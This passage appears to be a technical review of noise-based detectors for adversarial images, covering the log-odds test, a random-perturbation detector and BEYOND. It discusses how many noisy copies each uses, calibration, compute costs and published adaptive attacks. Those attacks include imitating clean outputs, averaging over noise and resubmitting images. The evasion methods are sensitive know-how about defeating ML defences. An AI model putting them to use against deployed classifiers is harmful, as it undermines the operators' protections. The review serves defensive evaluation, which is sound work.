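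The ImageNet results cover only this one attack at one strength. Roth and colleagues ran nearly all their further tests on CIFAR-10, citing a lack of computing power. There, the detector for the 7-layer network caught 96.1% of images from an L2 version of PGD at an FPR of 1.0%. It caught 91.6% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but at an FPR of 4.8%.

These attackers ignored the detector. The TPR fell when the researchers tested attacks that took it into account, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describe stronger attacks on the method. Attackers who could only query the defended system and train a substitute for it also had some success. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the log-odds test improved accuracy under such attacks by an average of 19.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of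 clothing.

### What the tenfold speed-up leaves open

Roth and colleagues use three kinds of noise: uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli, which draws from only two values. They apply each kind at several strengths and draw 256 copies for every combination of kind and strength, so the test takes more computation than 256 copies alone would. Each combination gives a verdict, and they use the majority verdict.

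The paper doesn't give the number of noise strengths used. With two strengths for each of the three kinds of noise, there would be six combinations, and 256 copies for each would make 1,536 copies per image. The ImageNet validation set would then take about 77 million passes, or a little over two hours on a B200 at the speed NVIDIA lists for ViT Base. With four strengths, the number of copies would double to 3,072. The running time would also double, because the rest of the test takes almost no time.

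In the appendix, Roth and colleagues say the test runs about ten times faster, with no large drop in performance, when it uses fewer copies and only the best combination of noise and strength. They don't say how many copies this faster version used, and they don't plot TPR or FPR against the number of copies.

This remark is weaker evidence for small n than it first appears, because it combines the savings from using fewer noise combinations and fewer copies of each. If running time is proportional to the number of copies, a tenfold speed-up from 1,536 copies leaves about 150. From 3,072 it leaves about 300, more than the 256 that a single combination uses in the full test, so dropping the other combinations could have produced the whole speed-up. The remark supports using one well-chosen kind of noise, but it doesn't show that 20 copies are enough.

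The strength of the noise also needs tuning. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tried five strengths of Gaussian noise on medical images. The best standard deviation ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the network and the type of scan. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path across a class boundary, the best value was 0.01. Voting over many combinations gives some protection against a poor choice, which an operator loses by keeping only one.

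Using fewer copies also requires resetting the thresholds. The score is an average over the copies, so it varies more when there are fewer of them, while σ_yz is the standard deviation for single copies and stays the same. Suppose that half of the variance for one class pair comes from differences between clean images and half from the noise, and that the scores are normally distributed. A threshold of 1.65 then gives an FPR of 1% with 256 copies, 1.1% with 20, and 5% with one.

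### Calibrating 999,000 class pairs

CIFAR-10 has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000. Each pair needs a mean, a standard deviation and a threshold, so ImageNet needs about 3 million numbers for each combination of noise and strength. These fit in 12 megabytes, so storage is not a problem. The extra pairs don't require extra forward passes either, because one pass produces all 1,000 logits. A picture of a beagle therefore contributes to all 999 pairs that start with "beagle".

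Calibration takes many passes because it uses so many images. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and Roth and colleagues describe calibration as essentially the same sampling procedure run over the whole training set. With 256 copies, that takes about 328 million passes for each combination. Six combinations would take almost 2 billion passes, or about 58 hours on the B200. The operator can store the results and calibrates each network only once, but a retrained network needs a new run.

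Calibration should be possible with less compute. The mean and standard deviation describe the changes in single copies, so one noisy copy of each training image is enough to estimate them. With 1,280 images, the error in the mean is typically about 0.03 standard deviations. If half of the variance comes from differences between images, using 256 copies of each would reduce the error only to 0.02. Running the original and one copy takes two passes per image, or 2.6 million for the training set. Roth and colleagues don't report trying calibration with a single copy.

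#### Too few images for separate thresholds

The thresholds are harder to estimate. A clean ImageNet image has 999 chances to trigger a false alarm, one for each alternative class. If each pair of classes had an FPR of 1% and the scores were independent, the detector would flag almost every clean image. On CIFAR-10, with nine alternatives, it would flag 8.6%. To keep the overall FPR at 1% on ImageNet, each pair's FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The scores of related classes tend to be correlated, which makes the real requirement less strict, but 1,280 images are still too few to measure rates that low.

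The calibration rule in *VoteAlign* shows how far short they fall. An operator chooses a target FPR, α, and a tolerated risk, δ, that the true FPR will turn out higher. The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score in the calibration set. With m clean images, even this threshold meets the rule only if (1 − α)^m is at most δ. For a risk of 5%, the smallest sets are:

| Target FPR | Clean images needed |
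|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

One class has enough images for a target of 1% per pair, but not for 0.1%. An operator could instead take each image's largest standardised score over all 999 alternatives and set one common threshold for it. This would use all the clean images to set the threshold, but it would treat every pair alike.

Roth and colleagues keep a threshold for each pair and describe the same procedure for both datasets. They choose thresholds that give the highest TPR at the target FPR on a separate set of clean and attacked images. The flagging rule assumes no particular attack, but the thresholds depend on the attacks in that set. They suspect that their results against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack would improve if they calibrated on L2 attacks instead of L-infinity ones.

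The clean images also have to resemble those the detector will process in use. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calibrated a different detector, which compares changes between a network's layers, for an FPR of 5% using 5,000 clean images with added noise. The FPR was 5.01% on other noisy images, but 54.25% on mirrored images and 65.60% on cropped ones. A service that accepts cropped or mirrored photographs would have to include them in the calibration set.

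### The random-perturbation detector: 50 copies

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* (Huang, Wang and Wang, IJCAI 2019) describes another detector, which doesn't use class pairs. It adds Gaussian noise to an image and measures the relative drop in the softmax probability of the predicted class. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is a relative drop of one third.

They repeat this for each copy, sort the results and keep 17 values, taken every 5% from the 10% point of the sorted list to the 90% point. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, then learns to tell the values for clean images from those for attacked ones. These values describe both typical and fairly extreme copies, and leaving out the ends limits the effect of outliers.

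The authors use 50 copies in their theory and in a CIFAR-10 experiment. They don't give a separate number for ImageNet, but they probably used 50 there too, because a later patent application, Wang and Huang (2021), *Adversarial Example Detection Method and Apparatus*, uses 50 as its example and repeats the same results.

The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-101 and the first 10,000 validation images. The detector was trained on 80% of the clean images and 80% of the successful attacks, and tested on the rest. Training therefore used at most 16,000 images and about 816,000 passes, roughly 400 times fewer passes than running 256 copies of every image in the ImageNet training set.

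The table gives the ImageNet AUCs. BIM is an iterative attack very similar to PGD, and SafetyNet is a detector that examines the network's internal activity.

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.869 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.461 | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| SafetyNet | 0.656 | 0.423 | 0.685 |

Both this detector and the log-odds test were evaluated on a ResNet-101, so a rough comparison is possible. Against PGD, the log-odds test has a TPR of 99.8% at an FPR of 0.8%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.998 × 0.992 = 0.990. This is clearly above this detector's AUC of 0.919 against BIM.

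The number of copies is only one possible reason. The attack settings may differ, and the two scores react differently when the model is confidently wrong. If noise cuts the gap between the top two logits from 20 to 10, the log-odds change by 10, but the top probability stays close to 1, falling by less than 0.01%. A score based on that probability may hardly change, however many copies it averages. On CIFAR-10, when Huang and colleagues raised the average confidence of Carlini-Wagner images from 0.73 to 0.97, the TPR of a detector trained on BIM fell from 95% to 83.7%.

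#### How far 50 copies can reach

Huang and colleagues also derive a link between the number of copies and the size of attack they can detect. They treat the class boundary as flat. If an attacked image lies at distance d from it, and the noise has standard deviation s for each pixel value, one copy crosses back with probability 1 − Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They require this probability to be at least 1/n. The chance that at least one of n copies crosses back is then at least 63%, and the greatest distance that meets the requirement is

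d_max = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n)

| Copies | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 s |
| 50 | 2.05 s |
| 256 | 2.66 s |
| 1,000 | 3.09 s |

Using 256 copies instead of 50 extends the reach by only 30%. Noise 30% stronger would extend it by the same amount without extra passes, but it would also disturb clean images more.

With 50 copies and s = 0.05, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, the TPR at an FPR of 5% stayed high up to an L2 attack size of about 0.1, then fell roughly linearly. Some larger attacks were still easy to catch, such as Carlini-Wagner, where images with an average change of 0.29 gave a TPR of 98.7%. This is probably because the attack stops just past the boundary, so a copy has to move only a short way to cross back.

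Their other CIFAR-10 tests include L-infinity attacks of size 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so saving the image would round the attack away. The attack size is also about 31 times smaller than the 8/255 that Roth and colleagues used.

The CIFAR-10 results at an FPR of 5% also depend on retraining the classifier with noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on normal images by about 1% to 3%. Without the retraining, the TPR against Carlini-Wagner fell from 98.7% to about 77%. The ImageNet results in the table come from an ordinary classifier.

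### Eight copies, or one

The calibration problem largely disappears with two classes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska make eight noisy copies of a medical scan, take the median change in the network's output and flag the scan if that change exceeds twice the standard deviation for clean scans. Across three networks, three types of scan and four attacks, they detected 94.8% of the attacks that had fooled the network, at an FPR of 3.0%. The predicted label has only one alternative, so noise that undoes the attack can only move the output towards the true class. Eight copies might work less well with 1,000 classes.

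Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use a single altered copy of each ImageNet image. They compare the two to estimate how quickly the network's output can change. A small attack can't move an image far past a class boundary, so they flag images whose margin is smaller than the change an attack within the budget could cause at that rate. On a ViT-B/16 with an L2 budget of 0.1, they caught every attack at a false positive rate of 3.6%.

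That budget is about 30 times smaller than the L2 distance PGD can cover at 2/255 on ImageNet. A larger budget raises the margin cut-off, so more clean images fall below it. On a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector wrongly flagged 93.6% of clean images. Retraining the network on attacked images cut this to 32.2%, with the TPR still at 99% or more.

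## Attacks that take the detector into account, and what extra copies are worth against them

Extra copies give a detector a more precise estimate of how an image behaves under noise, but an attacker who knows the detector can change that behaviour. Several groups have attacked one such detector, the log-odds noise test. It normally draws 256 copies for each kind of noise, so sampling error plays little part in its failures.

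### Averaging over the detector's noise

Roth and colleagues tested their own detector this way. An attacker can't predict which noise the detector will draw, but can prepare for its average effect. In their detector-aware attack, they searched for changes that fooled the network across 100 noisy copies, using the same noise source as the detector. They also tried attacking the statistical test directly and found that averaging worked better. The table compares the results with those for ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10.

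| Network | Ordinary attack, TPR (FPR) | Detector-aware attack, TPR (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

The false positive rates rose too, so the fall in TPR understates how much worse the detector became. At the original FPR of 0.2%, the wide ResNet's detector would have caught fewer than 71.4% of the attacks. The small classifier that restores labels also did worse. On the wide ResNet, it correctly labeled 56.0% of the attacked images, down from 92.7% under the ordinary attack, compared with 2.8% for the undefended network.

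Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it. Later attacks showed that the ones Roth and colleagues had tried were too weak to support this conclusion.

### Imitating the outputs of clean images

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry explain why attacks that used averaging were still so detectable. An image can score high on the log-odds test because its label is unstable under noise, or because the network was unusually confident before noise was added. Averaging makes the wrong label more stable, but PGD still raises the network's confidence far above its usual level.

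For example, suppose noise moves the log-odds of a typical clean image from −8 to −7.5, and those of an attacked image from −25 to −15. The attacked image's label is nowhere near changing, but the detector flags the image because its log-odds have changed by 10 instead of 0.5. To avoid detection, an attacked image needs to be classified with about the same confidence as a clean image and to be about as stable under noise.

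Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran built an attack with that aim in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. It searches for an image whose logits, with and without noise, resemble the average logits of clean images in the target class. They tested it on a ResNet-56 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and 256 noisy copies per image. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

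| Noise strength | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Attack imitating clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

At the three higher noise strengths, the test also caught over 96% of ordinary attacks at an FPR of 1%. The imitation attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so evading the detector barely reduced the attack's success rate. At an FPR of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these attacks, which means it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. The cone of wrong predictions that Roth and colleagues had found around attacked images was also absent.

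The last row of the table supports the point about confidence. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 pushes about nine in ten pixel values to pure black or pure white, so very little of the picture is left. The network's noisy outputs should be much the same for every image, and the score probably depends mainly on the network's confidence before the noise is added, which one forward pass gives. This would also explain why the detector caught the averaged attack most often in this row, since averaging does not lower confidence.

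Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar result on the wide ResNet for which Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4%. Their first attack imitated the logits of a clean image but ignored noise. The detector caught 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources, which required thousands of copies per image. The thresholds changed along with the number of sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of n, but the extra copies brought no visible benefit. When they also accounted for noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images, and all of them still fooled the classifier.

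### Retraining the detector

A natural defense is to train the detector on the new attacks. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the statistical test with a small neural network that takes as input an image's logits and the average logits of its 256 noisy copies. The network detected at most 1.6% of imitation attacks at an FPR of 5% when trained on ordinary attacks, and 62.7% when trained on imitation attacks. The researchers then targeted the retrained detector with a new attack, which reduced its TPR to 1.7%.

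They also alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The resulting detector caught 83.1% of the original imitation attacks, but only 2.9% of attacks made against its final version. The attacks in both experiments fooled the classifier as reliably as before, so after retraining, the attacker still did not have to choose between fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

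Large samples didn't help because extra copies shrink only the sampling term in the variance formula. An attacker who knows the detector chooses the image x and so has some control over the flip probability p(x), which the share of flips approaches as n grows.

In the running example, the flip probability is 0.05 for clean images and 0.40 for ordinary attacks. The table adds three detector-aware attacks that lower the 0.40 by different amounts.

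| Copies (flag at) | FPR | TPR, p = 0.40 | TPR, p = 0.15 | TPR, p = 0.05 | TPR, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2 flips) | 2.3% | 66.3% | 16.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 20 (4 flips) | 1.6% | 98.4% | 35.2% | 1.6% | 0.06% |
| 50 (7 flips) | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 63.9% | 1.2% | 0.006% |

If attacked images flip exactly as often as clean ones, the TPR equals the FPR for any number of copies. If they flip less often, which the imitation results suggest can happen, more copies make the detector worse. Extra copies still help a lot when an attack lowers the flip rate but leaves it above that of clean images. When attacked images flip with probability 0.15, going from 5 copies to 50 raises the TPR from 16.5% to 63.9%.

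The value of extra copies therefore depends on how far an attacker can push p(x) within the perturbation budget. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the imitation attacks could push the log-odds score into its normal range. Tramèr and colleagues note, however, that it is hard to make the logits of a network trained to resist attacks match those of another class, so their attack would probably fail against a log-odds test built on such a network. They leave open how well that combination would detect attacks and whether a better attack exists.

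Raising n is also a poor way to beat an attacker on computation. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 random draws to prepare their attack on a randomised classifier that took 10. To attack a network whose outputs jumped erratically, they averaged over 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, or 2 million gradient calculations per image. An attacker does this work only for the images that matter to the attack, while the operator has to process n copies of every image that arrives, and nearly all of those images are harmless.

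### Thirty passes through a randomised network

A detector can also randomise the network instead of the image. Feinman and colleagues proposed one that uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network on each pass. The detector runs an image through the network many times and flags it if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* with 30 passes, after finding that the number made little difference above 20.

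The detector caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner's first detector-aware attack failed, with 60% of the images still detected. They traced the failure to the attack's objective, which used the network's probabilities. These vary over several orders of magnitude, so they guided the search badly. Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective to search for images that fooled many randomised versions of the network at once, and the new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

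The 60% detection rate was due to a flaw in the attack, and the same is probably true of the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues reported. They compared it with the 2% of attacks that the dropout detector still caught, and took the gap as a sign that their method was stronger. But Carlini and Wagner got the 2% with an attack they had revised after a failure, whereas the 71.4% came from an attack that others later improved.

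The dropout detector did force attackers to change images more. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between an attacked image and its original rose about fivefold to 1.1, a change still too small to see. On MNIST it rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. The average successful CIFAR-10 attack would have exceeded a distance limit of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and considered this the only one they had not completely broken. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

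They did not measure how this extra distance depended on the number of passes. They attributed it to the attacker having to fool many versions of the network without knowing which ones the detector would draw. That suggests that how much the versions differ matters more than how many the detector draws.

### Attackers who can't see inside

All these attackers could inspect the network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues evaluated the log-odds test against attackers who could not. These attackers had between 1% and 100% of the training data and could send images to the defended system and see its answers. They used those answers to train a substitute network, then made images that fooled the substitute and hoped they would also fool the defended system.

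The gain of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is an average over five such attackers, and it grew with the attacker's resources. In the table, an attacked image counts as handled correctly if the system gave the right label or flagged it. The detector used 256 copies throughout.

| Attacker's share of CIFAR-10 training data | Handled correctly, no detector | Handled correctly, with detector |
|---|---|---|
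| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% |

Part of the protection may come from the fact that the detector returns no class label for a flagged image, so the attacker can't use that image to train the substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the gain never exceeded 6.5 points and was slightly negative for one attacker.

The test also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, a much larger drop than Roth and colleagues had reported. The attackers also did not try to imitate clean outputs, so the results probably overstate how well the detector works. An operator who keeps the network secret gets some protection on CIFAR-10, but this experiment gives no evidence that using more than 256 copies would increase it.

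### Sending the same image again

A small n weakens the detector when an attacker can try more than once. If the detector draws fresh noise for each submission, an image that it catches once may get through when resubmitted. The attacker can resend an ordinary adversarial example without designing it to evade the detector.

If an attacker's tries are independent, the chance that at least one of r tries gets past the detector is 1 − TPR^r. In the running example, a 5-copy detector has a TPR of 66.3%, so the chance that at least one of three tries gets through is 1 − 0.663³, or about 71%.

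| Copies (flag at) | Missed per try | At least one of three tries gets through | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2 flips) | 33.7% | 71% | 2 |
| 20 (4 flips) | 1.6% | 5% | about 43 |
| 50 (7 flips) | 0.0014% | 0.004% | about 50,000 |

Using 50 copies instead of 20 improves detection only slightly for a single submission. But if an attacker can submit an image a few hundred times, the 20-copy detector is nearly useless, while the 50-copy detector still works.

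An attacker who resubmits an image exploits only the sampling term in the variance formula. An image whose flip probability is as low as a clean image's gets through on almost any try, so resending it gains nothing. The log-odds test uses 256 copies, which leaves little sampling noise, so the 28.6% of attacks it missed on the wide ResNet would probably be mostly the same images each time.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack, and then doesn't have to make the image look completely normal to the detector. If a detector-aware attack lowers the flip probability only to 0.15, a 50-copy detector catches it 63.9% of the time, but the probability that at least one of three tries gets through is 74%.

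Tramèr and colleagues found a real case in a randomised classifier. It used 10 random draws for each class, and its scores varied so much that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resend an image until the classifier got it wrong, with an even chance of success within 7 to 14 tries. The researchers point out that more draws would fix this but slow classification.

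### Fresh noise or fixed noise

An operator can make resubmitting an identical image useless without running more copies. Using the same n noise patterns every time ensures that the same image always gets the same verdict. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) supports this approach. It finds that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who repeats attempts, and that many defences are just as robust without it. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible and also testing a non-random version of any defence that uses it.

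The drawback is that fixed patterns are predictable. An attacker who learns them has to account for only those n copies, and can check the verdict privately before sending anything. The attack is easier when n is small. In the running example, about one ordinary adversarial example in three passes any given set of five patterns, so an attacker with a handful of candidates will usually find one that works. With 50 patterns, only about one in 70,000 passes by luck, although a deliberate search could do much better.

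Tramèr and colleagues attacked the MNIST version of the same randomised classifier, and their adversarial examples succeeded 90% of the time against fresh random draws. When they fixed the draws, which did not change the classifier's accuracy, the success rate rose to 100%. The fresh draws had mostly made the outcome of each attempt uncertain, and had made the defence look slightly stronger in tests than it was.

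Keeping the patterns secret helps only until an attacker learns them. An operator could also compute them from the image and a secret key, so that every image gets its own patterns but an identical file always gets the same ones. An attacker could then change one pixel to get new patterns and another try. To prevent that, the operator would have to recognise near-identical images and limit how often anyone can send them, which requires storage and comparisons but no extra forward passes.

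With enough copies, the choice matters less against simple resubmission, because two independent sets of 256 patterns will usually produce the same result for an image, while two sets of five often won't.

### Measuring the whole system

Testing standards have tightened since these detectors appeared. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, check that the attack stays within its limits and report how often it fools the classifier. That rate matters because an attack that barely changes the image can evade the detector without fooling the classifier. Kalita and Singh's attack on their own detector had this problem.

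*A Few Large Shifts* reports a joint success rate, the share of images that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and 90% of those escape the detector, the joint success rate is 72%. Robust accuracy is the remaining share, here 28%. The paper's own detector, which compares a network's layers and draws no copies, had a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% at an FPR of 5% when used alone against attacks that took it into account.

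The tests of the log-odds method kept n at 256 or changed it together with the noise sources, so they can't show how robust accuracy depends on n. To find out, a researcher would have to prepare a new attack for each value of n, because an attack tuned to defeat five copies may fail against 50 even if a better attack would succeed. The researcher would also have to report whether the noise was fresh or fixed and how many submissions the attacker had, since a 5-copy detector that looks acceptable after one try can fail after three.

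## BEYOND: fifty augmented neighbours for each image

BEYOND, short for "Be Your Own Neighborhood", makes 50 augmented copies of each image, called neighbours, and runs them through a second network trained on unlabelled images. He et al. first described it in 2022 and presented a fuller version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Unlike Roth et al., they tested how detection changes with the number of neighbours. They ran this test against ordinary attacks and against an attacker who knows the detector.

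### Two counts from a second network

The second network is a self-supervised model called SimSiam. It is trained without labels to produce similar internal representations for two augmented versions of the same photograph. He and colleagues keep this network fixed and add two small attachments that process its output. The first is a single layer, trained on labelled images, that predicts a class label. The second has three layers and produces a list of numbers for comparing images.

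The detector makes the copies by flipping, cropping, recolouring and greying the image in random combinations. SimSiam was trained with the same changes, so they should barely affect its representation of a clean image. A fixed random seed produces the same combinations every time, so resubmitting an image cannot change the result.

The detector then makes two counts:

- The label count is the number of copies to which the second network gives the same label as the main classifier gave the original image.
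- The representation count is the number of copies whose representation is close enough to the original's. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

If either count falls below its threshold, the detector flags the image. Suppose an attacker has made the classifier call a cat a dog. The second network might label 44 of the copies "cat" and only 3 "dog", giving a label count of 3, whereas a clean image might score 46. Both thresholds are set using only clean images, to give the detector an FPR of 5%. Since either check can flag an image, neither can flag more than 5% of clean images on its own.

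As described in the paper, the detector adds to the representation count when a copy's similarity is *below* the cut-off, and then flags images with a low count. A detector rebuilt exactly this way would flag the most stable images, but the rest of the paper makes it clear that this is a slip.

The label count is also affected by ordinary disagreements between the two networks. On clean ImageNet images, the main classifier is right 80.9% of the time and the second network 68.3%, so the classifier must be right and the second network wrong on at least 12.6% of images. If more than 5% of clean images had no agreeing copies, the label check could not work at an FPR of 5%, however many copies it used. The problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the two accuracies are 91.5% and 90.7%.

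### Why the copies move away from an attacked image

He and colleagues support the representation check with a geometric argument. An attack shifts the image's representation, but augmentation disturbs the attacker's pixel changes, so the augmented copy's representation shifts less. If the original moves by 10 units and the copy by 4, the two end up at least 6 units apart, while a clean image and its copy stay close together.

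The argument assumes that an attack on the main classifier also moves the representation in the second network, and that augmentation weakens the attack. It does not depend on the number of copies, since one copy could reveal the gap. The others protect against cases where an augmentation leaves the attack intact.

Some augmentations weaken attacks more reliably than others. The researchers derived a condition under which an augmentation weakens an attack enough, then checked it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255. Rotation met the condition for 99.9% of the images and colour changes for 99.0%, but cropping met it for only 40.7% and horizontal flipping for 25.9%. A detector using colour changes, resizing and rotation had an average AUC of 0.971 over four attacks, compared with 0.926 for one using greyscale, flips and crops.

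The choice of second network made a larger difference. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.983 with MoCo v3, 0.965 with SimSiam and 0.893 with DeepCluster v2. DeepCluster v2 learns to match images to cluster centres and does not directly compare an image with its augmented versions. An operator can improve detection with a better network or better augmentations, without processing more copies of each image.

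### Detection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the TPR with 50 neighbours against attackers who ignored the detector. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% FPR | CIFAR-10, 3% FPR | ImageNet, 5% FPR | ImageNet, 3% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 51.7% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 69.5% | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.5% | 85.3% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
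| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 88.3% | 84.3% | 72.1% |

An FPR of 5% means 2,500 false alarms on the ImageNet validation set. Lowering it to 3% would avoid 1,000 of them, but the detector would miss 8 to 12 more of every 100 attacks. The log-odds test caught 99.8% of PGD attacks on an ImageNet network at an FPR of 0.8%, although its attacker had a quarter of the budget.

The AutoAttack row looks better than it should. AutoAttack normally counts a defence as beaten on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues list the four separately for ImageNet, with TPRs of 90.7%, 90.7%, 80.6% and 75.0%. These average 84.25%, the figure the later version gives for AutoAttack. An attacker who used only Square, the last of the four, would face a TPR of 75%.

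The layer-comparing detector in *A Few Large Shifts* performs at a similar level without drawing random copies, though part of its score uses a handful of transformations learned from clean images. On DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, its AUC against PGD was above 0.999, compared with 0.963 for BEYOND. The two were level against FGSM, and BEYOND did better against Carlini-Wagner, with 0.955 to 0.912. The BEYOND figures are identical to those that He and colleagues had published, so they are not a second test of BEYOND.

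### Varying the number of neighbours

He et al. tested 5, 10, 25, 50 and 80 neighbours on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with a range of perturbation budgets. Detection generally improved up to 50 neighbours, and using 80 added little. They published these results only as curves, so the exact loss in detection performance from using 10 neighbours instead of 50 is unknown.

Some levelling off is normal once real differences between images outweigh sampling noise. Extra copies may also add little variety, because all of BEYOND's copies come from four kinds of change, and the researchers observed many near-duplicates in large sets.

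Each image needs one pass through the main classifier. The second network runs once on the original and once on each of the fifty neighbours, and both neighbour counts use the outputs of these same runs.

| Neighbours | Passes per image | Passes for the ImageNet validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 12 | 600,000 |
| 25 | 27 | 1.35 million |
| 50 | 52 | 2.6 million |
| 80 | 82 | 4.1 million |

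When computation is a concern, He and colleagues advise using fewer neighbours, which they say would not significantly reduce performance. Going from 50 to 10 would save 77% of the passes. Their advice is based on the CIFAR-10 curves, and they don't report how performance varies with the number of neighbours on ImageNet.

The levelling-off point could be higher or lower on ImageNet. Cropping a large photograph can remove its subject, which makes the copies more varied, so more of them are needed. The agreement between the two networks probably also varies more across clean ImageNet images, and extra copies cannot reduce that variation. An operator could find out by repeating the sweep on a few thousand ImageNet images. This would take only one run with 80 neighbours, which also gives the results for every smaller number.

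### Time, operations and memory

The 2024 paper compares the computing resources BEYOND uses with those of other defences. LNG (Latent Neighborhood Graph) links the image to stored reference images in a graph, which another network then classifies. Mao and colleagues' method repeatedly adjusts the image to remove the attack. The comparison also includes four adversarially trained classifiers, which learned from attacked images. The table shows the one that uses the fewest computing resources.

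| Defence | Operations (billions) | Weights (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 38.8 | 254.4 | 1.21 |
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.1 | 38.46 |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.3 | 9.22 |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.6 | 1.12 |

BEYOND ran about eight times faster than LNG because it does not search a reference set. He et al. do not state the hardware or the number of images used for these timings, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute times.

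The operation count for BEYOND, 0.715 billion, almost certainly covers a single pass. Its second network on CIFAR-10 is a ResNet-18, which in its usual form for small images needs more than half a billion operations per image. Fifty-one passes would come to about 36 billion operations, close to the figure for the adversarially trained classifier. That total would also fit the times, which are nearly the same for BEYOND and that classifier.

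The correction reverses the paper's conclusion that BEYOND has a lower overall cost than LNG. He and colleagues calculate overall cost by multiplying operations, weights and time, and get 16.5 for BEYOND and 20.5 for LNG. With 51 passes, BEYOND's overall cost would be about 840. It would still be the faster detector, but only because a GPU can process the copies together. *A Few Large Shifts* repeats the figure of 0.715 billion operations for BEYOND. Its own detector takes 0.491 billion, so the comparison probably understates that detector's advantage.

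Using fewer neighbours would not shrink the second network, which has about 12 times as many weights as the ResNet-110 classifier in that comparison.

#### A comparison by Fujitsu researchers

Kaul, Babar and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) tested seven detectors on CIFAR-10 in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. One of the seven was their own, so they had an interest in the result. Their detector rounds pixel values to prime numbers under a secret key and checks whether an image has similar neighbours before and after rounding.

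| Detector | Time per image (seconds) | CPU memory (GB) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| MagNet | 0.012 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.105 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
| Multiple Perturbation Detector | 0.115 | 0.20 | 11.80 |
| Kaul and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.62 | 2.04 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| BEYOND | 0.152 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

BEYOND was the slowest of the seven, taking 27% longer than the Fujitsu detector and 30 times as long as feature squeezing. Kaul and colleagues also write that BEYOND needs substantially more memory because processing many copies of each image enlarges the network's activations.

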